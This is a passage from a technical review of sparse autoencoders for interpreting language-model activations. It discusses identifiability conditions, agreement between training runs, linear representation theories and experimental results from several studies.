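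Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) object in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* that concepts in a language model may well have similar directions. They give truthfulness and harmlessness as an example of concepts that are correlated by nature.

Chaudhry and colleagues instead leave the atoms free to overlap. They add a penalty on the squared length of the code, which makes the best code unique for any dictionary, even one with duplicate atoms. They also adjust the L1 penalty separately for each atom. But the unique best code may still be the wrong one. In the example with g₃ = (g₁ + g₂)/√2, the exact code for g₁ + g₂ with the smallest squared length has strengths 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71. It activates all three concepts, which neither of the two permitted codes does.

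The test used 1,024 synthetic directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. When all the directions shared a large common component, giving pairs a cosine similarity of around 0.9, over 95 per cent of the atoms in a TopK autoencoder stopped activating, compared with about 41 per cent in the proposed autoencoder. No autoencoder in the test used the usual measures for reviving inactive atoms, which probably made TopK look worse than it would in normal use. The true directions have spark 257 with probability 1, easily enough for 16 active concepts, so the difficulty comes entirely from near-dependence.

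### Building the condition into the decoder

Another option is to choose a decoder structure that makes dependence unlikely. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) allows each atom to be non-zero in only q of the p coordinates, which are chosen by a random mask fixed before training. If different atoms mostly use different coordinates, a small set of them cannot easily cancel out.

The mask is an expander if every set of n atoms, for n up to 2k, touches at least (1 − ε)qn different coordinates. With ε = 0, no two atoms in such a set would share a coordinate. The theorem also needs each atom to spread its weight fairly evenly. Let β be √q times the largest absolute entry of any unit-length atom, so that β = 1 means a perfectly even spread. If

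2β²ε < 1

then no 2k atoms are dependent, and every k-sparse code is unique given the decoder.

So the design guarantees a high spark only if the mask expands well enough and training keeps the atoms even. Counting shows how hard these conditions are to meet in the main experiment, which has p = 512 and k = 64. With q = 50, a set of 128 atoms has 6,400 non-zero entries but only 512 coordinates, so ε is at least 0.92 and the condition fails even for β = 1. With q = 7, a typical set of 128 atoms touches about 424 coordinates, but avoiding overlap would take 896. That makes ε at least 0.53, which is also too high. Mendoza-Smith presents the theorem as motivation for the design and says that it does not certify the experiments, and certifying an expander is NP-hard.

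Even when the condition holds, it only ensures that codes are unique for a known decoder. The dictionary theorems also require exact reconstruction, enough different supports, and the right numbers of atoms and active concepts. Using the mask also requires the network's concept directions to be zero outside a few randomly chosen coordinates, and there is no reason to expect that.

The experiments are consistent with this concern. On Pythia-70M, the relative reconstruction error was 0.541 for q = 7 and 0.415 for q = 200, compared with 0.342 for an ordinary decoder. Mendoza-Smith compared atoms by the inputs that activate them. By that measure, 81 per cent of the atoms for q = 7 were new relative to an ordinary dictionary, compared with 68 per cent for a second ordinary dictionary trained from another seed. The design mainly saves storage, since the decoder for q = 7 has 73 times fewer learned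 values.

### Inferring the spark from the encoder

A decoder might also acquire a high spark as a by-product of successful training. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Position* from what they call the round-trip property. The property holds if, for every code a with at most k active atoms, decoding a to Da and then encoding Da returns a.

The property implies a spark greater than 2k. Suppose some set of 2k or fewer atoms is dependent, so that Dh = 0 for a non-zero h with at most 2k non-zero entries. Splitting those entries into two groups of at most k gives h = a − a′, where a and a′ each have at most k non-zero entries. Then Da = Da′, so the encoder receives the same activation for both codes. It can return only one code, but the property requires it to return both a and a′.

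Song and colleagues derive the round-trip property from two conditions on training. Reconstruction must be exact, and every k-sparse code must be the code of some training input. If both hold, any k-sparse code a is the code of some input z. Exact reconstruction means Da = z, so encoding Da gives a again. But there are infinitely many k-sparse codes, because strengths vary continuously, so no finite dataset can meet the second condition. Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this condition on finite data and suggest diverse training data as an approximation.

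A more basic problem is that the encoder they analyse can't have the property when there are more atoms than dimensions and k is at least 2. It takes the inner product of the activation with each unit-length atom and keeps the k largest in absolute value. O'Neill and Klindt's rank argument shows that, in that case, no linear map followed by such a selection can return every code exactly, even if the encoder's weights aren't tied to the atoms.

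An encoder that solved the sparse coding problem perfectly would avoid this difficulty, but its round-trip property would be equivalent to a spark greater than 2k, so proving one would be no easier than proving the other. With a real encoder, a round trip may fail because the encoder is weak rather than because the spark is low, and a successful round trip is evidence only about the code tested.

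Song and colleagues found that TopK autoencoders agreed well between runs on synthetic data, but this is not evidence for the round-trip argument, because the true mixing matrix met the spark condition before training. The data came from 16 random directions in 8 dimensions with three active at a time, and such directions have spark 9 with probability 1.

If the round-trip property held, the learned dictionary would satisfy the spark condition. Identifying that dictionary with the network's concepts would still require the activations to be sparse linear mixtures with the same number of concepts and the same sparsity. Song and colleagues describe it as an advantage that their consistency guarantee does not refer to a ground truth, because people can then use it even if they cannot justify assumptions about how the data arose.

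### Learning from pairs of inputs

Changing the data can remove the need for the spark condition. Joshi and colleagues train an autoencoder on differences between the activations of two inputs. If z = Gc and z̃ = Gc̃, then

z̃ − z = G(c̃ − c)

and every concept that has the same strength in both inputs cancels out. Only the concepts that vary within some pair matter. If their columns of G are linearly independent, each difference has exactly one explanation in terms of them. The remaining columns may depend on one another in any way.

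Sparsity then singles out the individual concepts. Suppose half the pairs differ only in "cat" and the other half only in "car". Each difference has one non-zero entry when written in the true directions, but two when written in "cat plus car" and "cat minus car". More generally, Joshi and colleagues prove that the best reconstruction with the correct average number of changes recovers the directions up to order and scale, under two conditions. For each varying concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must, between them, change all the other varying concepts. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. The result holds even if all but one of the varying concepts change in every pair.

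Pairs can also resolve an ambiguity that single inputs can't. When Hebrew poetry is the only poetry in the data, the learned poetry atom can include any amount of the Hebrew direction and still fit exactly. But if a pair consists of Hebrew prose and Hebrew poetry, with Hebrew equally strong in both, their difference contains only the poetry direction. A poetry atom with some Hebrew mixed in would then need a second atom to cancel the Hebrew.

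The method replaces the spark condition with a stronger condition on a smaller set of concepts. It still assumes linear mixing, a known number of varying concepts and the correct sparsity level. The number of varying concepts cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so they cannot be in superposition with one another. This restriction is plausible for carefully chosen pairs of texts, but Joshi and colleagues suggest that in practice any two texts can be paired at random. Over a broad collection of text, almost every concept would then vary in some pair, and the independence assumption would fail if the network has more concepts than dimensions.

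Tests of the method used final-layer activations from Gemma 2 2B and measured how closely learned entries correlate with known labels. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | TopK trained on the same data | Linear classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changing at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
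| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

The gain is largest for correlated concepts that change separately, where the theory predicts that differences should help most. The advantage is smaller on the three established datasets, and for refusal it is within the variation between runs. The labelled classifier's scores of 0.90 and 1.00 show that the refusal and sycophancy labels were linearly readable from the activations, so the unsupervised method missed information they contained.

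These tests also depart from the theorem in the number of atoms they use. Nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text, so Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder as many atoms as the activation has dimensions. When they increased the number of atoms beyond the number of varying concepts, the correlation with the true concepts dropped substantially, but steering became more accurate. An autoencoder trained on pairs can therefore give a useful steering direction even when its atoms no longer match the changed concepts one-to-one.

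## What agreement between training runs shows

Because there is no list of a language model's true concepts to check a dictionary against, researchers can instead train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting weights and compare the two dictionaries. Published results range from less than a third of atoms in common to an average similarity of over 0.8, partly because researchers measure agreement in different ways.

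### Matching atoms

Because the order of atoms is arbitrary, the atoms of two dictionaries have to be paired before they can be compared. The usual method computes the cosine similarity between every atom in one and every atom in the other, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Another method, which needs less computation, pairs each atom with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several atoms then share a partner. The choice seldom matters. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a 98 per cent overlap between the atoms matched by the two methods.

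It matters much more what one computes from the pairs.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Mean similarity | Average absolute cosine similarity of matched atoms |
| Share above a threshold | Fraction of atoms whose partner has a similarity of at least 0.7 |
| Strict share | Fraction of atoms for which separate matchings of encoder rows and decoder atoms pick the same partner, both with a similarity of at least 0.7 |
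| Support overlap | For one input, the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either |
| Mean correlation of codes | Average correlation, over many inputs, between the strengths of matched atoms |

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports versions of the first three side by side. Other papers report only one. Some of them use "mean correlation coefficient" to mean the similarity of atoms, and others use it to mean the correlation of codes.

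Correlations between codes can mislead when the concepts themselves are correlated. Suppose a run recovers one concept exactly, but its other two code entries both follow the sum of two further concepts, which have equal variance and correlation ρ. The mean correlation with the true concepts is then

(1 + 2√((1 + ρ)/2)) / 3

The score is 0.80 when the two concepts are uncorrelated and 0.98 when ρ = 0.9, although the run mixes them equally badly in both cases. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) derives the formula for this score and warns that positive correlations inflate it.

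### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 atoms on the output of one feedforward block of Pythia-160M. The runs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed. The strict share between two runs was 42 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a dictionary of 131,072 atoms on Llama 3 8B.

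Adding runs reduced the number of unmatched atoms only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of a run's atoms had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many runs were added. Many of these atoms were easy to label. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell active from inactive examples with 87 per cent accuracy. Its assigned partner in another run responded to single characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but should not be read as a complete list of the features a network uses.

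Song and colleagues argued against this pessimism. Their TopK autoencoders had a mean similarity between runs of about 0.80 on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 atoms, and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 atoms. In their synthetic test with 16 random concept directions in eight dimensions, the mean similarity to the true directions was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for a standard ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty.

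The value of 0.63 is barely above chance. Random vectors in eight dimensions are often close together, so the best matching between two unrelated sets of 16 has a mean similarity of about 0.6. The standard autoencoder may therefore have learned almost nothing about the true directions. For two sets of 16,384 random atoms in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, the chance level is only about 0.15, so an agreement of 0.80 there is strong evidence that the runs found common structure.

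### Why the figures differ

The mean similarity and the share of atoms above a similarity threshold can give different impressions of the same dictionaries. If half the atoms match at 0.95 and the other half at 0.65, the mean is 0.80, while the share is 50 per cent with a threshold of 0.7 and 100 per cent with one of 0.6.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, and matched each dictionary with one trained on 500 million activations. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B.

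| Autoencoder | Training activations | Encoder and decoder pick the same partner | Strict share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

After training on 5 million activations, two-thirds of the BatchTopK atoms had a consistent counterpart in the 500-million-activation run, but only one in 45 pointed in nearly the same direction. Reconstruction was often close to that of the larger run after 25 to 50 million activations, so it is a poor indicator of whether two dictionaries contain the same atoms.

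Independent runs might agree even less than this. Ghosh and colleagues describe three matched pairs, and in two of them the atoms have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With thousands of atoms, this would hardly ever happen by chance, so the runs probably started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose suspect the same of a study that matched atoms across layers of Gemma 2, because Google DeepMind initialised every autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection with the same seed.

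The measure does not explain the whole difference between Paulo and Belrose's results and those of Song and colleagues. Of Song and colleagues' 16,383 matched pairs, 83 per cent had a similarity above 0.58, and the looser criterion alone is unlikely to account for the gap between that figure and Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent. Dictionary size also matters. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added atoms or raised k, and rose with longer training. Their dictionaries were two to eight times as large as Song and colleagues' dictionary for Pythia-160M. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders of that smaller size on GPT-2, with k = 64, and compared only decoder atoms. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs at a threshold of 0.7.

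Song and colleagues also tried several sparsity settings for each type of autoencoder on Pythia-160M and reported the one with the highest agreement. For TopK this was k = 20, the smallest value they tried. Their figures therefore show how much agreement careful tuning can achieve, and autoencoders tuned for reconstruction may agree less between runs.

The two studies rank the autoencoders differently. In Paulo and Belrose's tests on GPT-2, ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more between runs than TopK ones, and earlier studies had found that smaller ReLU dictionaries shared over 90 per cent of their atoms. In the conference version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2026) suggest that TopK's abrupt switching makes a difficult optimisation problem harder. On Pythia-160M, however, Song and colleagues measured mean agreement of 0.47 for the standard ReLU autoencoder and 0.82 for TopK.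 Many atoms in their ReLU dictionaries were almost never active, which pulls down the mean. The ranking therefore seems to depend on the training recipe as well as the activation function.

### Which atoms recur

Atoms that are active more often tend to agree better. Song and colleagues sorted the matched TopK atoms on Pythia-160M by how often they were active:

| Activations per million tokens | Atoms | Mean similarity between runs |
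|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

They explain this with a synthetic model in which groups of concepts differ in frequency and the dictionary is too small to represent every concept. A group's share of the atoms grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so common groups received more than a proportional share and rare groups had too few atoms to represent their concepts.

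But frequency is a weak predictor for an individual atom. Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched atoms that were active more often than atoms that recurred in every run. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether statistics from a single run can predict which atoms will recur. Given a stable and an unstable atom, frequency alone identified the stable one 61 per cent of the time, and six statistics together did so 87 per cent of the time. Stability also depended steeply on sparsity. After a billion training tokens, about 64 per cent of atoms were stable at k = 64 and 56 per cent at k = 128, but almost none were at k = 256.

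Gerasimov and colleagues examined the atoms that almost never reappeared in other runs. Deleting these atoms did little harm to reconstruction, even when the researchers deleted four times as many of them as of the stable ones. Word fragments came up in 39 per cent of their labels, against 11 per cent for the stable atoms. Although the individual directions changed from run to run, they spanned a similar subspace. This would also happen if the concepts behind them always occurred together, like Hebrew and poetry in the earlier example.

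The evidence for this explanation is limited because the subspace is large. Its effective dimension was 59 to 65 per cent of the full space, or about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and agreement on a subspace that large reveals little about individual concepts.

### Better codes during training

If encoder errors spoil the dictionary during training, replacing the encoder should make runs agree more. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested this by computing every code with the iterative solver FISTA instead of an encoder. They then refitted the strengths of the selected atoms without the L1 penalty, to undo the shrinkage it causes, and penalised similar atoms that were active on the same input.

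They trained the method and six other autoencoders on activations from two language models and two vision models, with three dictionary sizes, three sparsity levels and three seeds. Their method averaged a similarity of 0.84 between matched atoms and a correlation of 0.78 between codes, compared with about 0.71 and 0.57 for the other six. Its lead over the best competitor on each measure was only 2 per cent for atoms but 13 per cent for codes. The gain in codes is useful because matching atoms do not guarantee matching codes, as the tests by Nelson and colleagues on Pythia-160M showed.

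Near-duplicate atoms can also inflate the similarity score between runs. In Choi and colleagues' results on the vision model CLIP, a version without the penalty on similar atoms had a higher mean similarity than the full method, 0.85 against 0.78, but 5,564 of its 12,288 atoms were near-duplicates of others. If many atoms lie close to a few directions that every run finds, they match easily and raise the average without adding concepts. When Choi and colleagues removed the duplicates, the score of the version without the penalty fell.

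Two atoms with similar directions may still affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends also testing whether removing one atom of a matched pair changes the network's output in the same way as removing the other.

### What disagreement rules out

If the activations have a unique true dictionary, two runs that differ by more than order and scale cannot both have found it. Two atoms count as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which means they are within about 46 degrees of each other. If two runs each have an atom within 22 degrees of the same concept, those atoms are at most 44 degrees apart and therefore match. So if an atom has no match in another run, either it is more than 22 degrees from every concept, or the other run has no atom within 22 degrees of the concept it is close to.

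Training runs can therefore disagree in two ways even when their dictionaries contain true concepts. A dictionary with surplus atoms can include every concept and fill the remaining places differently each time. Song and colleagues observed something close to this with 80 concepts and 160 atoms. The best-matching atoms had a mean similarity of 0.95 to the true concepts, but agreement between the two full dictionaries was only 0.77. A dictionary with too few atoms could, in principle, contain a different selection of true concepts in each run. The 30 per cent figure for Llama therefore shows that the dictionaries cannot all be complete and correct lists of concepts, but it does not show that any particular atom is wrong.

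### Agreement on the wrong atom

Agreement supports a much weaker conclusion, because the runs share the same training objective, architecture and text. In the parent and child example, every run that reaches the lowest L1 loss learns the same merged atom in place of the child's atom and assigns the same codes. All the measures in the table above therefore give a perfect score, even though the merged atom is wrong. Using more seeds or more text of the same kind would give the same result.

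Ghosh and colleagues prove that training runs on different amounts of data converge to the same atoms if the runs share an objective, their samples represent the data well enough, training reaches the optimum, and all optima contain the same atoms. This result is about the optimum of the loss, which need not be the dictionary that generated the data.

Too strict a sparsity limit can have the same effect. Song and colleagues warn that when runs agree closely but reconstruct poorly, the limit may be too low and the runs may be consistently missing features. Exposing a shared bias would require changing something the runs share, such as the loss or the sparsity limit.

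Agreement between runs is therefore necessary for the claim that training reliably finds the true dictionary, but it is not sufficient.

### When agreement tracks the truth

Nevertheless, agreement followed the truth closely in the synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues. Across all methods and settings, the correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. A short calculation shows when to expect this. Let g be a concept's true direction, and suppose two runs learn the unit-length atoms

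d = cos θ g + sin θ e and d′ = cos θ g + sin θ e′

where θ is the size of the error and the unit vectors e and e′, both perpendicular to g, give its direction in each run. The similarity between the atoms is

d · d′ = cos²θ + sin²θ (e · e′)

If the errors are unrelated, e · e′ is close to zero in a high-dimensional space, and agreement is the square of recovery. Atoms with a similarity of 0.9 to the truth then have a similarity of about 0.81 to each other. Agreement therefore rises with recovery but is always lower, which fits Song and colleagues' observation that agreement acts as a practical lower bound. If both runs make the same error, e · e′ equals 1 and the runs agree perfectly, however large θ is.

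Training runs were unlikely to make the same error on the synthetic data that Choi and colleagues used. They drew between 3,072 and 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, mixed them linearly, and chose the active concepts independently, so no concept was the child of another. The dictionary sizes they report equal the numbers of concepts, and TopK's limit of 60 active atoms equals the average number of active concepts. Most remaining errors would come from optimisation and limited data, and these errors can differ with the seed. Recovery also ranged from nearly complete to almost none across the settings, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. With equally common concepts, TopK's similarity to the true directions fell from 0.98 with the fewest concepts to 0.18, close to chance, with the most.

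In an experiment by Song and colleagues, agreement between training runs rose without better recovery of the true concept directions. They divided 800 concepts in 20 dimensions into equal groups and drew each input's eight active concepts from a single group. As the number of groups rose from 1 to 100, agreement between runs increased from 0.62 to 0.67, while similarity to the true directions stayed at about 0.74. Random atoms would score about two-thirds on similarity to the true directions, because each has 800 directions to match in only 20 dimensions.

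With 100 groups, each group has exactly eight concepts, so all eight are always active together. If their strengths are independent and Gaussian, as in the main synthetic test, the rotation ambiguity described earlier makes the eight directions unidentifiable. Agreement between training runs was still highest in this setting.

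## The argument that learned features are the true concepts

Because separate training runs can agree on a wrong atom, agreement alone can't show that a dictionary contains a network's true concepts. Someone who believes that it does needs an argument like this:

1. Activations are sparse linear mixtures of definite concepts.
2. The mixture meets conditions that make those concepts unique, up to order and scale.
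3. The trained autoencoder attains the unique solution.
4. Therefore its atoms are the directions of those concepts.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The dispute is over whether the premises hold for language models, and partly over what makes a concept "true".

### What "true" could mean

A concept might count as true because it is one of the real-world causes that shaped the text, because the network computes with it, or because it belongs to the shortest description of the activations. A concept can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

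*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on records of Othello games. Researchers trained linear classifiers to read the board from the model's activations. Classifiers for whether a stone was black or white were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while classifiers for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99 per cent. The network's linear variable is therefore ownership, not the colour an observer would use to describe the board. If black and white are +1 and −1, ownership is the stone's colour multiplied by the colour of the player to move, so whether the same direction means "black" or "white" depends on whose turn it is.

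The shortest description can also be ambiguous. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one atom for each colour and one for each shape needs six atoms, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with one atom for each combination needs nine, but only one is active. Which description is shorter depends on how we weigh the number of atoms in the dictionary against the number that are active.

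### How far concepts are linear

Lee and colleagues distinguish two versions of the linear hypothesis, a distinction they credit to Lewis Smith. The strong version is that every feature a network uses has a direction, and the weak version is that some do. The argument above depends on something close to the strong version, because the uniqueness theorems assume that the whole activation is a sum of concepts.

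The weak version has a lot of support. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and the latitude and longitude of places. In Claude 3 Sonnet they found one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and raising its strength made the model write about the bridge. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also summarises general reasons to expect directions. Networks consist largely of linear maps, which handle directions easily, and many layers rescale their inputs, which changes a vector's length more than its direction. But the same paper calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for standard transformer language models.

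Linearity also varies between concepts. In two models that Lee and colleagues discuss, relations whose members often appear together in text, such as country and capital, had linear representations, but rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, did not. Even the evidence from word analogies is inconsistent, since one set of word embeddings solved 75 per cent of the analogies in an early test but fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one.

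Some concepts seem to need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that the days of the week and the months each lie on a circle in activation space, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues also found curves and surfaces for colour, age and temperature in Llama 3.1 8B. When they gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

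A circle is still a linear mixture in a narrow sense, since each of its points can be written as

cos θ g₁ + sin θ g₂

But rotating g₁ and g₂ together gives another pair of axes that describes the circle equally well. As with Hebrew and poetry, which always occurred together, the activations determine the plane but not the two directions within it. So a circular concept can satisfy the linear mixing premise but violate the uniqueness premise.

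A sparse autoencoder can represent such a concept with a small fixed group of atoms that spans the plane, or with atoms that each cover one stretch of the curve, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. In their tests, autoencoders often mixed the two, with many redundant atoms active at once. They suggest that one reason training runs disagree is that each run can divide the same curve in different places. They model activations as sums of points on curved surfaces, with linear concepts as a special case, but they do not claim that real networks fit this model.

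Circles in a plot do not refute linear concepts, because correlated strengths are enough to produce curves, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) point out in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Suppose the seven days have perpendicular directions, and text about one day activates that day's concept at strength 1 and its two neighbours at strength ½. The first two principal components of the seven activations then place the days evenly around a circle and account for 81 per cent of the variance. The calendar arithmetic is better evidence that the circle is itself a unit, because it concerns how the network uses the circle.

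### When training produces linear codes

Theory could support the linearity premise by showing that training leads to linear codes. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) outlines such an argument, in which networks trained to classify recover the underlying concepts up to a linear map, and sparse coding then separates them.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, work out when this happens. In their model, an invertible and possibly nonlinear process turns a concept vector c into an input, such as an image. A network turns the input into a p-dimensional activation, and a linear readout predicts the label from it. The log-probabilities of the labels are linear in c, apart from a normalising constant, and depend on r independent linear combinations of the concepts.

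- If p is at least r, then at the lowest possible loss the part of the activation that the readout uses is an exact linear function of c.
- If p is smaller than r, the best activation is generally a nonlinear function of c.

In their simulations with r = 8, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one whenever the activation had fewer than eight dimensions. With eight or more dimensions, both encoders reached nearly zero error.

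Superposition fits the first case if there are more than r concepts, because the labels then depend on the concepts only through a compressed mixture. If the concepts are s-sparse and the compression matrix has spark greater than 2s, the network's linear map has the same spark and sparse coding can recover the concepts.

The theorem covers only what the readout uses. The rest of the activation can depend on the concepts in any way, and an autoencoder has to reconstruct that part too. The theorem also applies to the layer just before the output, as do the other theoretical derivations of linearity that Lee and colleagues review, whereas researchers often train sparse autoencoders on middle layers. For a language model, nobody knows whether r is smaller than p. If predicting the next word well depends on more combinations of concepts than the layer has dimensions, the theorem favours nonlinear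 codes.

### Uniqueness and what training attains

Nobody has been able to check the uniqueness conditions on a real network, and they would need checking even if activations were linear mixtures. Real text also contains concepts that always occur together. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating an autoencoder's output as the unique set of features.

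Artificial data can satisfy the conditions by design, so experiments on it test only whether training finds the solution. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mixed 3,200 concepts using random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 concepts active at a time. Such directions have spark 101 with probability 1, which is more than enough for 20 active concepts. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of atoms and sparsity.

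When all concepts were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. This is a stronger success than the complete recoveries described earlier, which involved no superposition, because here there were 32 concepts per dimension. But BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 concepts, and two other designs did about as badly, even though all three explained around 67 per cent of the variance. When the most common concepts were about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common concepts. The third premise can therefore hold under superposition, but whether it does depends on the autoencoder's design and how often the concepts occur.

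### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues make the best case that autoencoders find something definite. They postulate linear mixing, derive predictions from it, and test those predictions.

Their notion of a dictionary is stricter than the usual one. It includes a rule that gives every input a non-negative code with at most k active atoms, and the atoms must have unit length and satisfy

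‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for a fixed γ above zero and every vector v with at most 2k non-zero entries. This is the lower half of the restricted isometry property, and it makes each code unique.

Suppose the network's own concepts form such a dictionary, with d concepts and at most s active. The uniqueness theorem says that another dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly must be the same, up to order, if it meets any one of these conditions:

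- It has d atoms and a limit of s active atoms.
- It has a limit below s, whatever its size.
- It has fewer than d atoms and a limit below 2s.

No dictionary meets either of the last two conditions, because such a dictionary would differ from the original. Using even one fewer atom therefore requires at least twice as many active atoms on some inputs.

The proof links each concept to the competing atoms that reconstruct its direction. If the competitor's limit is below 2s, any group of n concepts is linked to at least n competing atoms. By Hall's marriage theorem, each concept can then be matched to a different competing atom, so the competitor has at least d atoms.

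The coloured shapes show that the factor of two can't be improved in general. Suppose the colour and shape in each input always have equal strength. The nine combinations, such as "blue square", can then be the concepts, with s = 1. The six separate colours and shapes form a smaller dictionary that uses exactly twice as many atoms per input, which is consistent with the theorem. If the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, the activations for blue squares spread over part of a plane, and no finite dictionary can describe them all with one atom each. Whether "blue square" counts as atomic therefore depends on how the strengths vary, even if "blue" looks simpler to a person.

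The theorem also assumes that, for every set of s concepts, some inputs activate exactly that set, with strengths varied enough that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains them. Like the earlier richness conditions, this assumption is too strong for real text. Single-coloured shapes also violate it, because no shape is both blue and red.

Hillar and Sommer's earlier theorem does not require a competing dictionary to satisfy the isometry inequality, but it fixes the number of atoms and the sparsity. Peng and colleagues let both vary but require the inequality, which a trained dictionary with two nearly opposite atoms satisfies only for a tiny γ. Their theorem also does not exclude a competitor of the same size that uses one more active atom. For example, g₂ can be replaced with a unit vector along g₂ − ½g₁. Inputs with concept 2 but not concept 1 then need an extra atom, and every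 code stays non-negative.

### The recovery principle

The uniqueness theorem concerns exact dictionaries, but real ones are too small and only approximate. Peng and colleagues' second result, the recovery principle, covers these. Rank the concepts by how often they occur, let pᵢ be the probability that concept i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all concepts after the m most common. If a dictionary with m atoms has a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, it contains a close match for every concept with

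pᵢ ≥ C T(m)

where C does not depend on m or on the number of concepts. Larger dictionaries thus recover a growing list of concepts, starting with the most common.

The number of guaranteed concepts may grow slowly with the number of atoms, m. If the probabilities fall as 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the number of guaranteed concepts grows as the square root of m. Going from 4,096 atoms to 131,072 would then multiply that number by less than six. Peng and colleagues found that autoencoders did much better than this in simulations.

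The principle assumes that exactly s concepts are active on every input and that the dictionary uses the same s. It also assumes that the strengths spread over their whole range and that, for any two concepts, each sometimes occurs without the other. A separate theorem allows parent and child concepts. It guarantees an atom for the parent and one for each child, each active on nearly the same inputs as its concept. It doesn't guarantee the child's exact direction, because the child's atom can still contain a multiple of the parent's direction. The theorem assumes that a child can be stronger than its parent, which rules out the merged atoms in the earlier examples of absorption because they would sometimes require a negative code for the parent.

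### Three predictions and their tests

Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on 90 million texts represented by two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mostly for search and comparison. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 atoms, and two atoms counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

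| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many atoms in a small dictionary recur in every larger one | Match 4,096 atoms with each of five larger dictionaries | 73% recur at every size for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron |
| Dictionaries trained on different text share atoms | Compare dictionaries of 16,384 atoms from five collections of text | 26 to 59% shared, against at most 15% for principal components |
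| Large dictionaries contain both parents and children | Look for atoms that detect word prefixes, places and species at several levels | Detection is best at every level with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms |

In these results, the larger dictionaries had about as many broad atoms as the smaller ones, plus many more specific atoms. This counts against the view that larger dictionaries simply divide concepts ever more finely. By contrast, K-means, a standard clustering method, produced steadily narrower clusters as their number grew.

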